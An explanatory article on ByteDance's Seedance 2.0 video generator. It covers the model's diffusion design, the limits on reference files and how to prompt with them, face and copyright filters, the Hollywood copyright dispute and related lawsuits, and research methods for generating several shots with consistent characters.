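# Multi-shot storytelling and reference-video control in ByteDance's Seedance 2.0

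## What Seedance 2.0 is and how it makes picture and sound together

Seedance 2.0 is a video generation model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A user types a description of a scene (the prompt), can also add pictures, video clips or sound recordings, and gets back a clip of 4 to 15 seconds with a soundtrack. ByteDance Seed, the company's AI research group, released the model in China in early February 2026. It is available in the chatbot app Doubao, in the image and video app Jimeng, and on Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service. The group's fullest account of the model is a technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), which consists mostly of test results.

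A shot is a continuous stretch of video from one camera, and a cut is the instant where one shot ends and the next begins. A conversation filmed first over one person's shoulder and then over the other's has two shots and one cut. A reference is an uploaded image, video or audio file from which the user tells the model to copy something, such as a face, a camera movement or a voice.

ByteDance sorts the model's work into three kinds of job. The launch announcement, ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), has sample prompts for each:

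- Text-to-video starts from words alone. Example: two figure skaters wobble in a spin, recover, and land a jump together.
- Image-to-video starts from a picture plus words. Example: a girl in a still image finishes hanging up her laundry, then takes another garment from the bucket and shakes it out.
- Reference-to-video starts from one or more references plus words. Example: a 15-second film with its character from one image, its setting from another and its props from a third.

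Both image-to-video and reference-to-video accept a photograph, but they use it differently. In image-to-video, the photograph is normally the opening frame, and the action continues from it. In reference-to-video, it supplies something such as a face, which can appear in any shot, at any size and from any angle. The photograph itself may never appear on screen. ByteDance also counts editing or extending an existing clip as reference-to-video, because the user supplies the clip as a file.

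### From noise to video

ByteDance has not published the internals of Seedance 2.0, but *Seedance 1.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes those of the first version. Although details have surely changed since, the paper shows how a model of this family works. Seedance 1.0 is a diffusion transformer. "Diffusion" means that the model starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time. The "transformer" is the neural network that removes the noise, and it is the same type that underlies chatbots.

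Raw video is a huge amount of data, with three color values for every pixel of every frame, so Seedance 1.0 first compresses it with a separate network called a variational autoencoder. The network's encoder turns video into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latents), and its decoder turns latents back into pixels. The encoder shrinks the video 4 times in time, 16 times in height and 16 times in width, and keeps 48 numbers for each cell of the grid. A block of 4 × 16 × 16 pixels holds 3,072 color values, so this is a 64-fold reduction. For a five-second clip of 864 by 480 pixels at 24 frames a second, the encoder turns 121 frames into 31 layers of 30 by 54 cells, or about 50,000 cells in all.

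The diffusion model works entirely on this grid, where a distant face 16 pixels wide is one cell across, and the decoder produces a picture only at the end. This saves a lot of computing, but the team points out that the quality of the autoencoder's reconstruction limits how real and how sharp a generated video can be.

Next, training. The *Seedance 1.0* paper gives the objective by name, as flow matching with velocity prediction. In its usual form, flow matching takes a clean latent video x₀ and random noise ε of the same shape, and blends them:

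xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

The number t sets how noisy the blend is, from 0 (clean) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network receives the blend xₜ, the value of t, and the conditions c, meaning the text and any frames the user has supplied. From these it has to predict the velocity, which is the direction in which the blend moves as t grows. That direction is ε − x₀. Training makes the following error as small as possible:

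L = E ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

Here v is the network's prediction, the squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences over all the numbers in the grid, and E means the average over many videos, noise draws and values of t. For example, suppose one number in the grid has a clean value of 2, the noise is −1 and t is 0.5. The blend is then 0.5 and the velocity is −3. If the network correctly predicts −3, we can recover the clean value from the blend, since 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2.

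The team drew t from a logit-normal distribution, which favors middling amounts of noise, then shifted it toward more noise for longer and higher-resolution videos. These videos need more noise because their neighboring pixels and frames repeat so much information that a small amount of noise hides very little.

To generate a clip, the system starts from pure noise at t = 1, uses the network to predict the velocity, moves a short step against it, and repeats until t reaches 0. A single jump to t = 0 would produce a blur, because at the start countless different videos would fit the prompt, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is roughly their average. A short step settles only the rough layout, which the next prediction can build on, and later steps add detail. The team then trained the network to use fewer steps, a technique known as distillation, which together with other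 engineering made generation more than ten times faster.

Within each step, the parts of the video have to be consistent with one another. Both sleeves of a jacket should be the same blue, for example, and still be that blue four seconds later. Transformers handle this with attention, an operation that updates each cell of the grid (called a token) with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. The number of pairs of tokens grows with the square of the number of tokens, so full attention on the five-second clip above would involve about 2.5 billion pairs in every layer.

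Seedance 1.0 avoids this by splitting the work between two types of layer. Spatial layers connect tokens only within a frame, which brings the count down to about 81 million. Temporal layers connect tokens across all the frames, but only inside a window covering part of the picture. When a character walks from one side of the frame to the other, information about them therefore has to pass through both types, moving across the picture in spatial layers and through time in temporal layers.

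Text enters through the same operation. A language model turns the prompt into tokens, which join the picture tokens in the spatial layers, with separate weights for words and for pictures. The team had trained Seedance 1.0 on long, dense captions that describe appearance, action and camera movement, but users tend to type much shorter prompts, so a second language model first rewrites the prompt in the style of those captions. Rewriting can distort what the user meant, and the team added a round of training on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites to reduce this. ByteDance has not disclosed whether version 2.0 keeps the rewriting step. If it does, some apparent failures of the video model to follow a prompt may actually come from the rewriting.

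Seedance 1.0 also learned to cut between shots from its training data. The team split its source videos into clips of at most 12 seconds, which could contain several shots. For clips with several shots, the network received the shots in order, each with its own caption, and position markers tied the words and pictures together in one sequence. The model can therefore generate cuts itself, without a later editing step to join separate clips.

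Human raters picked the best and worst of competing videos, and the team used their choices to train three scoring models: one for stable structure and how well the video matched the prompt, one for motion, and one for appearance. The team then adjusted the generator to raise the combined score. The main model of Seedance 1.0 produces only 480p video (480 pixels high), and a second diffusion model, the refiner, enlarges it to 720p or 1080p and adds texture.

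### Adding the soundtrack

Seedance 1.0 made silent video. One way to add sound is dubbing, in which a second model generates audio to match the finished video. But if a character's mouth moves in a way that fits no sentence, the audio model can't change the picture to fix it.

ByteDance's next version generated picture and sound together. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a diffusion transformer with one branch for picture, one for sound, and a "cross-modal joint module" between them. The paper gives little detail on how this module works, but it says the whole framework is based on MMDiT, a design from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. In MMDiT, two kinds of token keep their own weights but share one attention operation. *Seedance 1.0* already used it for words and pictures. In 1.5 pro, the sound and picture tokens probably influence each other in much the same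 way while both are still noisy. If so, the model would form the image of a slamming door along with its bang, and lip movements along with the spoken word.

The team wrote captions that described sound as well as picture, selected footage in which the two matched, and trained one model on four tasks: video with sound from text, video with sound from an image, and the silent version of each. They later trained the model on human preferences, using scoring models that rated the audio as well as the picture.

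### What ByteDance has disclosed about version 2.0

The public description of version 2.0 is much less detailed than the first paper, which had whole chapters on design, data and training. The technical report describes a unified, efficient, large-scale architecture that generates sound and picture jointly and accepts text, images, audio and video as input. ByteDance also mentions an upgraded audio module with two-channel sound and a faster variant, Seedance 2.0 Fast. In the launch announcement, it credits "the efficiency of a sparse architecture" and joint training on several kinds of media. ByteDance has not disclosed the model's size, its training data, its training objective or how reference files enter the network.

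ByteDance had already used "unified" for the two-branch design of 1.5 pro, so the word does not settle whether 2.0 still has two branches. "Sparse" commonly means either that each token passes through only part of the network's weights (a mixture of experts) or that attention skips most pairs of tokens. Either would help with longer clips. At the compression rates of Seedance 1.0, fifteen seconds of 480p video comes to about 147,000 tokens, and full attention over them would need almost nine times as many pairs as for a five-second clip. ByteDance had also used sparse attention to speed up generation in 1.0, so that meaning is perhaps a little more likely, though this is a guess.

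### How a reference file can steer the result

How Seedance 2.0 processes references is also a matter of inference, but the *Seedance 1.0* paper describes two mechanisms that could handle them.

One way is to supply some of the video's frames. Alongside the noisy latents, Seedance 1.0 receives a second grid of the same length, with clean frames where the user has supplied them and zeros everywhere else. A mask of ones and zeros marks which frames to follow. The second grid is empty for text-to-video and holds the first frame for image-to-video, so one network can do both. The team made image-to-video 20% of the tasks in video pre-training, then raised it to 40% because the ability remained underdeveloped at the lower share. The refiner takes in an entire video in a similar way, with the small version of the clip enlarged and stacked frame by frame with the noise.

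This works well when every supplied frame has a definite place in the output, as when extending a clip (known frames first, blanks after) or making an edit that leaves most of the picture unchanged. It does not suit a portrait of a character, which corresponds to no particular frame.

A portrait more likely enters the model the way text already does. The encoder turns the picture into latents, the resulting tokens join the sequence, and the model attends to them wherever the character appears. This would require little change to the old design. The encoder of Seedance 1.0 treats a still image as a one-frame video, and the position markers already allow words and pictures to alternate, which would suit a prompt that mentions "@Image 2" mid-sentence. Version 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips in one request, and it seems unlikely that all of these could go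 in as frames with fixed positions. The model may well use both mechanisms, each for a different kind of job.

If that is right, references add computing time. At the sizes used above, a still image would add about 1,600 tokens, and a five-second video would add as many as the clip itself. The more important consequence for users is that a portrait's tokens encode the face, coat, lighting and wallpaper together, and nothing in the file marks which of these the user wants. Training can teach the network some sensible habits, but the user has to specify the rest in the written prompt.

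### Releases up to December 2026

The Seedance versions have followed each other quickly. *TREND-10K* (2026), a dataset paper on judging video quality, dates the Seedance 1.0 paper to 11 June 2025 and the release of 1.5 pro to 16 December 2025. ByteDance announced version 2.0 on 12 February 2026 in a post that describes the launch as recent, so the first users had it somewhat earlier. The model's identifier on Volcano Engine ends in 260128, which probably stands for 28 January 2026, because the identifier of 1.5 pro ends in 251215, matching the day before its release. The technical report for 2.0 followed in April.

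Version 2.5 came out on 31 July 2026. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), it builds on the joint-generation architecture of 2.0, doubles the maximum length of a single generation to 30 seconds and accepts far more reference files. ByteDance's publications about 2.0 are therefore still relevant to the current model, even where the limits have changed. According to 李's *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, the company added Seedance Space, an immersive video model built on 2.5, on 2 December. The newspaper had reported on a cheaper model, Seedance 2.0 mini, on 16 June.

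Seedance 3.0 may arrive in late December. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) traces that date to a social media post by the filmmaker Junie Lau. ByteDance has not announced a date or any features.

### How to read the scores

ByteDance produced most of the detailed scores for Seedance 2.0 itself, with help from outside experts, using its own test set, SeedVideoBench 2.0. The usual scale is 1 to 5. For the previous edition of the test, ByteDance defined 1 as "Extremely Dissatisfied" and 5 as "Extremely Satisfied", which makes 3 neutral. The usability rate is the share of clips that score 3 or more, so "usable" is a modest standard. In text-to-video, for example, the motion in Seedance 2.0's clips averaged 3.75 and had a usability rate of 97.55%, but only 67.18% of the clips reached 4, which leaves about three in ten at exactly 3. Reference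 alignment, or how closely the output matches the reference, is also scored from 1 to 5. Task following is scored from 1 to 3 and measures whether the model did the kind of job the user asked for with the files provided. When Seedance 2.0 had to copy a subject from an image, it averaged 2.80 for task following, with 80% of the clips scoring 3 and the rest 2. ByteDance rated prompt following from 1 to 5 in text-to-video and image-to-video, but from 1 to 3 in reference-to-video. The model's 3.43 in text-to-video and 2.52 in reference-to-video are therefore on different scales, and the lower number does not mean a worse result.

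## Choosing reference files, giving each a role, and what is refused

To start a reference-to-video job, the user picks the reference files, checks them against the limits, and says in the prompt what the model should take from each. Filters also check the files and usually reject photographs of real people.

### How many files, and how large

ByteDance Seed allows 9 images, 3 video clips and 3 audio clips in one request, 15 files in total, but several products allow only 12. Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026), the Firefly app's help page for the model, gives this limit, as does the *Seedance 2.0* one-pager from Artlist, which sells stock footage and AI video tools. In these products, someone who uploads nine images can add only three video and audio clips combined.

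On Artlist, reference videos must total 2 to 15 seconds, and audio clips no more than 15. Civitai's *Seedance video generation* gives the same 15-second total and a minimum of 2 seconds for each clip. The page is for developers who send jobs through Civitai to BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud service outside China. Three clips that use all 15 seconds average five seconds each, so it helps to trim each clip to the one movement that matters. Artlist also requires reference video to be 480p to 720p, which means lowering the resolution of most phone footage first.

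Civitai also lists file limits. Images can be up to 30 MB, with sides between 300 and 6,000 pixels and a width between 0.4 and 2.5 times the height, which allows upright phone photos but not wide panoramas. Videos must be MP4 or MOV files of up to 200 MB, and audio clips must be WAV or MP3 files of up to 15 MB. PixMax, another service that offers the model, gives the same image limits in *Seedance 2.0 Multimodal Video Support*. Accepted image formats vary slightly (Artlist takes AVIF, Civitai takes the iPhone's HEIC), but all three services accept JPEG and PNG.

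Seedance 2.0 does not accept audio as the only reference file. Artlist requires at least one image or video with it, and Civitai lists 2.5 as the only version that accepts audio alone.

Version 2.5 raised most of these limits. ByteDance Seed announced limits of 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips per request. *How To Use Seedance 2.5* (2026), a guide that BytePlus edited for the model-hosting company fal, also gives the limits on total length. The cloud company Cloudflare confirms that 2.5 accepts audio without other reference files.

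| | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 9 | 30 |
| Video clips | 3, up to 15 seconds in total | 10, up to 30 seconds in total |
| Audio clips | 3, up to 15 seconds in total | 10, up to 30 seconds in total |
| All files together | 12 | 50 |
| Audio without an image or video | No | Yes |

Some products allow less than the model does. Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0* page opens with ByteDance's limits of 9, 3 and 3, but its list of settings allows only four reference images, one reference video and clips of up to 12 seconds. It also rules out reference images at 1080p and caps the prompt at 2,000 characters. PixMax recommends keeping English prompts under 1,000 words, which is about three times Cloudflare's limit. It says a very long prompt scatters the important information, so the model may follow only part of it.

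### Naming a file and giving it a role

Each uploaded file gets a name from its type and its place in the order. In Firefly, the first image becomes Image1 and the first video Video1, and the user types @ in the prompt to call up the name. ByteDance's examples put a space in it, as in "@Image 1". The name only identifies the file, so the user also has to tell the model in the prompt what to copy from it.

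The BytePlus guide on fal recommends saying what each file defines and, if something else in the file could end up in the video, what to ignore. In one sample prompt, a picture of a potter supplies the face, hair and green apron, and the prompt excludes the background. A video supplies the timing of the hand movements, and the prompt excludes the person, clothes and room. The guide is for version 2.5, but the names work the same way in 2.0.

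Each file needs its own sentence in the prompt. The guide warns against writing that images 1 through 4 show four characters "respectively", because that wording doesn't match each character to a particular image. Labels drawn inside the pictures are not a substitute for these sentences. Several views of one object could also produce duplicates, such as four desk lamps from four photos of the same lamp. The guide's sample prompt for this case assigns each image a side of the lamp and adds that the video must contain only one lamp.

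When a clip already shows the movement and camera work accurately, the guide advises naming only the qualities to copy, because a written description may conflict with the clip.

ByteDance's test results suggest that mix-ups happen. The technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, claims only that the model has "fewer issues of missing or confused input materials" than its competitors. In the launch announcement, ByteDance also says it still has to improve consistency across several subjects, so careful pairing probably matters most when two or more characters share the screen. The risk of mix-ups is also a reason to upload fewer files. RunDiffusion (2026), a service for running AI models, suggests prioritizing the files that most affect the look or rhythm of the video.

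### A worked example

Suppose that someone wants a ten-second clip of a woman opening an umbrella on a railway platform at night. They have four files:

- Image 1 is a painted portrait of the woman in a red raincoat, standing in a flower shop.
- Image 2 is a painting of the platform, with two passengers on a bench.
- Video 1 is an eight-second computer animation. A gray mannequin walks across an empty studio, stops and opens an umbrella while the camera circles it.
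- Audio 1 is ten seconds of piano music that ends in applause.

All four fit the limits. A hurried user might write:

> Make a beautiful video with the woman, the station, the movement and the music from these files.

A person could work out most of what this prompt means, and the model may too, but the prompt leaves a lot open, and the word "beautiful" doesn't clarify any of it. The portrait includes a flower shop, so the model has two settings to choose from. The passengers on the bench could join the action, or one of them could end up in the red raincoat. "The movement" could mean the mannequin's walk, the camera's circle or both, and the mannequin's gray surface could carry over to the woman. The applause might stay in, although nobody on the platform is clapping.

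A better version deals with each file in turn and then describes the scene:

> @Image 1 defines the woman's face, hair and red raincoat. Ignore the flower shop.
>
> @Image 2 defines the railway platform, its lamps and its wet paving. Ignore the two passengers.
>
> @Video 1 defines the walk, the opening of the umbrella and the circling camera. Ignore the gray figure and the studio.
>
> @Audio 1 is the background music. Leave out the applause.
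>
> At night, in light rain, the woman walks along the empty platform, stops under a lamp and opens a black umbrella. She is the only person in the video. The video has the same painted style as the two images.

The last paragraph repeats the action despite the advice against it. The BytePlus guide makes an exception for rough animations like this one, which mainly supply movement and spatial layout. The prompt still has to specify who is moving, where, what they are doing and in what visual style. The applause would be easier to remove before uploading, by cutting the last seconds off the music file. The same goes for anything else the user can crop or trim, since the model can't copy what isn't in the file.

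### When a fixed first or last frame works better

The example uses reference mode. Seedance 2.0 can also use a picture as the clip's first or last frame, which many products call first-and-last-frame mode. In Firefly, the user chooses between the two modes by uploading under "Frames" or "Media".

RunDiffusion recommends frame mode when the user has only a starting or ending image and the text determines the motion and story. It recommends reference mode for mixing pictures, video and sound, or for precise control over motion and camera. The choice also depends on whether the whole picture matters or just something in it. If an advertisement has to end on a perfume bottle exactly centered on a white background, a last frame fixes that composition, which a reference can't guarantee. A first and last frame also suit a change with a known start and finish, such as an empty room that fills with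 furniture.

Reference mode works better than a first frame for a character who appears in several shots. A first frame shows the character from only one side, so the model has to fill in the rest. In reference mode, the user can supply, for example, a front view, a side view and a close-up of the character's coat.

Whether reference files can be combined with a first or last frame depends on the product. Cloudflare doesn't allow reference images with either frame, and it accepts a last frame only if there is a first one. The model itself seems more flexible, because ByteDance's tests included jobs that combined a motion clip with a first frame. RunDiffusion's instructions also include a prompt that uses @image1 as the first frame and takes the camera movement from a video.

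On Civitai there is no button for the mode. The site works it out from the files:

- One image becomes the opening frame.
- Two images become the first and last frames.
- Three or more images, or any video or audio clip, switch the job to reference mode.

Someone who uploads only portraits of two characters would get a clip that begins on one portrait and ends on the other. This could easily surprise them if they expected a scene with both characters.

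Aspect ratio matters more for frames than for references. According to the BytePlus guide, a clip in version 2.5 takes its aspect ratio from the first image, and a last image with a different ratio may come out stretched. Firefly has a cropping tool for this.

### Using the larger limits of version 2.5

The BytePlus guide recommends using well under the maximum of 50 files. For the most stable results, it suggests 1 to 8 different subjects across the images and 1 to 5 across the videos, with 5 to 10 seconds of video for each. Users can try 9 to 12 subjects in images, but the guide warns that stability may drop as the number of files grows. For a large cast that also needs several views of each character, it recommends separate images over a collage.

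The main difficulty with so many files is keeping track of what belongs to whom. The guide recommends naming every character, prop and place and tying each name to one file before describing any action. In its museum example, a sample case belongs only to the conservator and a record board only to the registrar, and the prompt forbids the characters from swapping clothes, positions or dialogue. Each scene then lists only the names it needs. The aim is for the model to pick the right files for each moment, when most of what the files show is off screen.

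Version 2.5 also infers the type of job from the user's files, according to Scenario's *Seedance 2.5* (2026), a help page from a company that offers the model. Civitai adds that BytePlus may treat a job with reference files as editing or extension if the prompt contains a word like "add", "remove" or "extend". The job can then fail after waiting in the queue because its settings don't suit that task. Civitai suggests rephrasing the prompt or dropping the reference files.

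### Real faces and protected characters

In a note in its launch announcement of 12 February, ByteDance required anyone using a real person's portrait as a reference to verify their identity or get prior legal authorization. Under that rule, people could use their own face if they proved who they were, or someone else's with permission.

Companies that resell the model are stricter. Firefly refuses any reference image or video in which it detects a real human face, and Adobe mentions no exception for people who have consented. Civitai reports the same ban from BytePlus for both 2.0 and 2.5, and doesn't charge for rejected jobs. Because the ban includes videos, it also blocks a clip of a dancer supplied only for the dance, which is why the worked example above uses a mannequin.

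Invented people are allowed. Adobe's users can describe a person in the prompt, and Civitai accepts a user's own recent Seedance clips as references, so a generated character can return in later clips. This exception is probably necessary because faces generated by Seedance can look much like photographs, and a filter based on appearance alone would reject many of them.

Fictional characters are the other restricted group. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, a spring 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that ByteDance's video editor CapCut blocks uploaded images with real faces or copyrighted characters. ImagineArt, another reseller, bars both as well. To block a character, the software has to identify it, which is a different task from detecting a face. An original design that resembles a famous character might therefore be blocked too, although ByteDance hasn't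 explained how its filter works.

When CapCut got the model, The Batch found it unclear whether the safeguards also applied to outside companies' products. Adobe's and Civitai's rules have since made this clear for real faces in uploaded files. It is still not fully clear for copyrighted characters, because ImagineArt's rule may be only a term of use and not an automatic check. Availability also differs by company, as CapCut offers the model in the United States and Japan but ImagineArt doesn't.

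Clips from CapCut also carry an invisible watermark, according to The Batch. Such a mark is generally a pattern in the video that software can detect but viewers don't notice. It can help trace a clip to an AI model afterward, but it doesn't stop anyone from making the clip. On Cloudflare, developers have to switch on watermarking, and the setting's description doesn't specify whether the mark is visible.

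### The dispute with Hollywood

The best-known Seedance clip appeared on 11 February 2026, a day before ByteDance's announcement. According to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026), the filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on X and wrote that it came from a two-line prompt. Other users put lifelike versions of stars into scenes from superhero films and video games. Some of these clips had millions of views within days, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

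The same week, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group of the big Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale" on the service's first day. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said the service lacked "meaningful safeguards against infringement" and called on ByteDance to stop immediately, Screen Daily reported. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also condemned the use of its members' voices and likenesses. Its complaint is separate from the studios' because a studio can own the copyright in a film character, but copyright doesn't cover an actor's face.

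Individual studios sent legal letters. Disney called the use of its characters a "virtual smash-and-grab", and Warner Bros. argued that ByteDance had trained the model on the studio's material as "a deliberate design choice", according to a news report on ArcaMax. The MPA followed with a cease-and-desist letter on 20 February, alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes it as the group's first such letter to a major AI company.

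According to The Batch, the studios wanted an end to training on their works and a block on clips based on them. A filter on uploaded files does not fully meet either demand. If Robinson really used only two lines of text, such a filter had no file to check.

On 15 February, ByteDance acknowledged the concerns in a statement to AFP and promised in general terms to strengthen its safeguards. In March, two US senators, the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Peter Welch, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. They called the promises "a delay tactic" and demanded that the company shut the model down, according to *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, from Blackburn's office. ByteDance kept the model running and later released version 2.5.

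The tone had changed by 17 August, when ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding on protecting copyrighted material in Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) lists TikTok, CapCut and the video app Dreamina among the services that offer these models. Rivkin cited months of "constructive engagement" and said the two sides would strengthen the guardrails further. ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, said the company respects intellectual property and sees protecting rightsholders as part of responsible innovation. ByteDance told Reuters that its newer models have stronger protections (Business Standard, *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group*, 2026). TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026)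 also reported new safeguards on the platform.

Because of the agreement, the filters on film characters will probably stay and get stricter. It's less clear what else the agreement settles. The reports by PetaPixel, Reuters and Piracy Monitor mention no payment, no license and no promise by the studios not to sue. The public statements cover what the models produce, but not the complaint about training data. SAG-AFTRA is not a party to the agreement, so the actors' objections remain unresolved.

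### The state of the lawsuits

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing MiniMax, the Chinese company that runs the video generator Hailuo, over both its training and its output. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the court refused to dismiss the claims. It found that it had jurisdiction over the companies behind MiniMax, one in Shanghai and one in Singapore, and that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement, including "near perfect likenesses" of their characters. A studio that sued ByteDance could cite this ruling, although it is an early one.

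In a different kind of case, the YouTube creators Ted Entertainment, Matt Fisher and Golfholics sued ByteDance's US company in a federal court in California. They allege that ByteDance copied millions of YouTube videos without permission to train its text-to-video products. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names one of these products as MagicVideo, a separate model from Seedance. ByteDance's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Complaint* (2026) gives the filing date as 23 December 2025, about seven weeks before the launch of Seedance 2.0, so the suit did not arise from the viral clips.

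The creators amended their complaint in April, and ByteDance asked the court to dismiss the amended version too (*Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint*, 2026). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 2 October. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, she found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's technical protections. The creators still have to prove their allegations, because at this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

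## Generating several shots with the same characters and style

Seedance 2.0 can make a short sequence of shots from a single prompt, with the same people, clothes and setting in each. CNBC called this "multi-lens storytelling" and described it as the headline feature, according to PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026). The phrase is probably a literal translation, since the Chinese word for a shot, *jingtou*, also means a lens.

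### Why cuts are hard for a video model

Within a shot, each frame looks almost the same as the one before it, so a model can get most of the next frame right by moving things slightly. But suppose a wide shot shows a woman in a red raincoat at the far end of a railway platform, and the video then cuts to a close-up of her. Nearly every pixel changes at once, yet the model has to show the same face in far more detail, keep the coat's color and buttons, and match the lamplight.

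If the model keeps too much of the previous shot, the cut turns into a camera movement or doesn't happen at all, and if it keeps too little, a different woman appears in a similar coat.

Generating several shots is difficult partly because many teams split their source videos into single shots before training, so the training clips contain few cuts. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MSBench*, tested 14 systems on scripts with several shots and found that models trained this way often turn a whole script into one long take. Six of the 14 systems also missed more of the requested cuts when consecutive shots shared a location than when the location changed, by 13 to 47 percentage points. Seedance 2.0 showed no significant difference. ByteDance trained version 1.0 on clips that could contain several shots, and if it did the same for 2.0, that would help explain the result.

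### How published systems handle a cut

Attention by itself ignores order, so a transformer needs some way to mark where each token sits in the video. A common method is rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each token's numbers by an angle proportional to its position. The attention between two tokens then depends on the difference between their angles. With a step of θ per frame, frames m and n differ along the time axis by

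(m − n) θ

This formula has no place for cuts. If a cut falls between frames 100 and 101, the two frames differ by θ, like any other pair of neighbors, and nothing in their positions tells the network that a new shot has begun. *MultiShotMaster* (2025), which describes a research system, solves this by adding a fixed extra angle φ at every cut. In simplified form, the difference between a frame in shot i and a frame in shot j becomes

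(m − n) θ + (i − j) φ

Frames 100 and 101 now differ by θ + φ, and the network can learn that this combination means a new camera view within the same story. The extra angle adds no weights to train. The system also compresses each shot separately, so no latent contains frames from both sides of a cut.

*Seedance 1.0* describes a different arrangement, in which each picture token has three coordinates (time, height and width), each text token has one, and each shot has its own caption.

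Separate captions don't fully keep the shots apart, however. If every word is visible to every part of the video, descriptions can leak. An umbrella that should open in the fourth shot might already be open in the second. MAVIN, a system from Peking University and the team behind Kling (a competing video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou), blocks these leaks by limiting which words each moment can use. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIN*, divide the script into three levels:

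- The global caption tells the whole story and applies throughout.
- Each shot caption has a start and an end time and applies only between them.
- Each role caption describes one character. The description of their looks applies in the shots where they appear, and the description of their voice applies while they speak.

The system enforces these limits inside the attention operation. It adds log M to the relevance score between each video token and each word, where M is 1 if the word applies at that moment and 0 if it doesn't. Words that apply keep their scores because log 1 is 0, and all other words get a weight of exactly zero because log 0 is minus infinity.

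Similarly, the tokens of a shot can attend only to the reference portraits of characters in that shot. Each portrait also has a learned label that helps the network distinguish similar characters. For training, the team altered the poses and actions in the portraits so that the system would learn to recognize the person instead of copying the picture.

Most of MAVIN's improvement in placing cuts comes from its design rather than its training data. MAVIN builds on an existing model, OVI, which scored 0.50 for placing cuts, on a scale where 1 means every cut falls on the exact frame requested. Training OVI on the new data raised this only to 0.54, while the full MAVIN design reached 0.99. The likeness of characters from shot to shot improved much less, from 0.61 to 0.63, though the software that measured it may miss some of what people notice. When viewers had to pick the most consistent characters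 from 11 systems, they chose MAVIN's 42% of the time. MAVIN handles clips of up to 15 seconds and, in its main version, three custom characters.

*DÉCOUPAGE* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Ant Group and Zhejiang University, handles cuts where picture and sound change at different moments. In an L-cut, a speaker's voice continues after the picture cuts to the listener, and in a J-cut, the next shot's sound starts before its picture. To allow this, the method gives picture and sound separate schedules on a shared timeline. Picture tokens use the description of the current shot, and sound tokens use the descriptions of whatever should be audible at that moment.

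An L-cut creates another problem, because a model that has learned to match lips to speech may move the silent listener's mouth. Découpage generates an additional audio track without speech and uses it to guide the picture whenever the speaker is out of view. The weight of this silent track is

α = S (1 − V)

where S is 1 while someone is speaking and V is 1 if the speaker is in the shot. So α is 1 only when the audience hears someone it can't see. On the team's measure of unwanted links between the listener's face and the speech, this reduced the score from 1.78 to 0.33 and added less than 2% to the computing time.

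The team tested Découpage's cuts on 200 scripts of 15 seconds each, counting a cut as correct if it came within half a second of the requested time. Découpage scored 0.99 out of 1, while a version without the separate schedules scored 0.34 on a subset of the scripts. The full system scored 0.76 on 60-second scripts.

Neither paper scores Seedance 2.0. Wang and colleagues mention it only as related work, and Liu and colleagues compare MAVIN with other systems. It is also unclear whether ByteDance uses anything similar. The results show how much exact timing helps when a system receives it as structured data, whereas Seedance 2.0 users normally type the times into the prompt as ordinary text, which the model has to interpret.

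### Three ways to direct a sequence

The easiest way to generate several shots is to describe the story and let the model plan them, which ByteDance Seed calls "prompt-driven camera planning". One early user, whose post PetaPixel reproduced, gave the model a casual prompt and a picture of their company's martial-arts character and got a 15-second fight scene. They had no complaints about the shot breakdown, the action or the sound, and said it took five minutes to get an effect that a business partner had failed to produce in a day.

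This approach suits someone who wants ideas or doesn't mind which shots they get better than someone who needs particular shots. In the image-to-video tests in *Seedance 2.0*, the model scored 3.53 out of 5 for following loose, creative prompts of the kind ordinary users write, while Google's Veo 3.1 scored 3.87.

A shot list gives more control. Luma AI's *Advanced Seedance 2.0 Workflows* (2026), a guide from a company that makes AI video tools, recommends dividing the prompt for a 10- to 15-second clip into timed steps. Its example has four shots at a futuristic train station: a wide view at sunrise, a traveler stepping onto the platform, a close-up of a glowing ticket, and a final view as the train arrives. The guide advises keeping each step simple enough for its time slot and avoiding contradictory camera directions, such as a fast zoom in with a static camera.

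Time ranges in a prompt don't by themselves signal a cut. In one of its prompts for version 2.5, ByteDance Seed divides a Peking opera scene into 0–5, 6–10 and 11–20 seconds but asks for one continuous take. Users who want cuts should ask for them explicitly.

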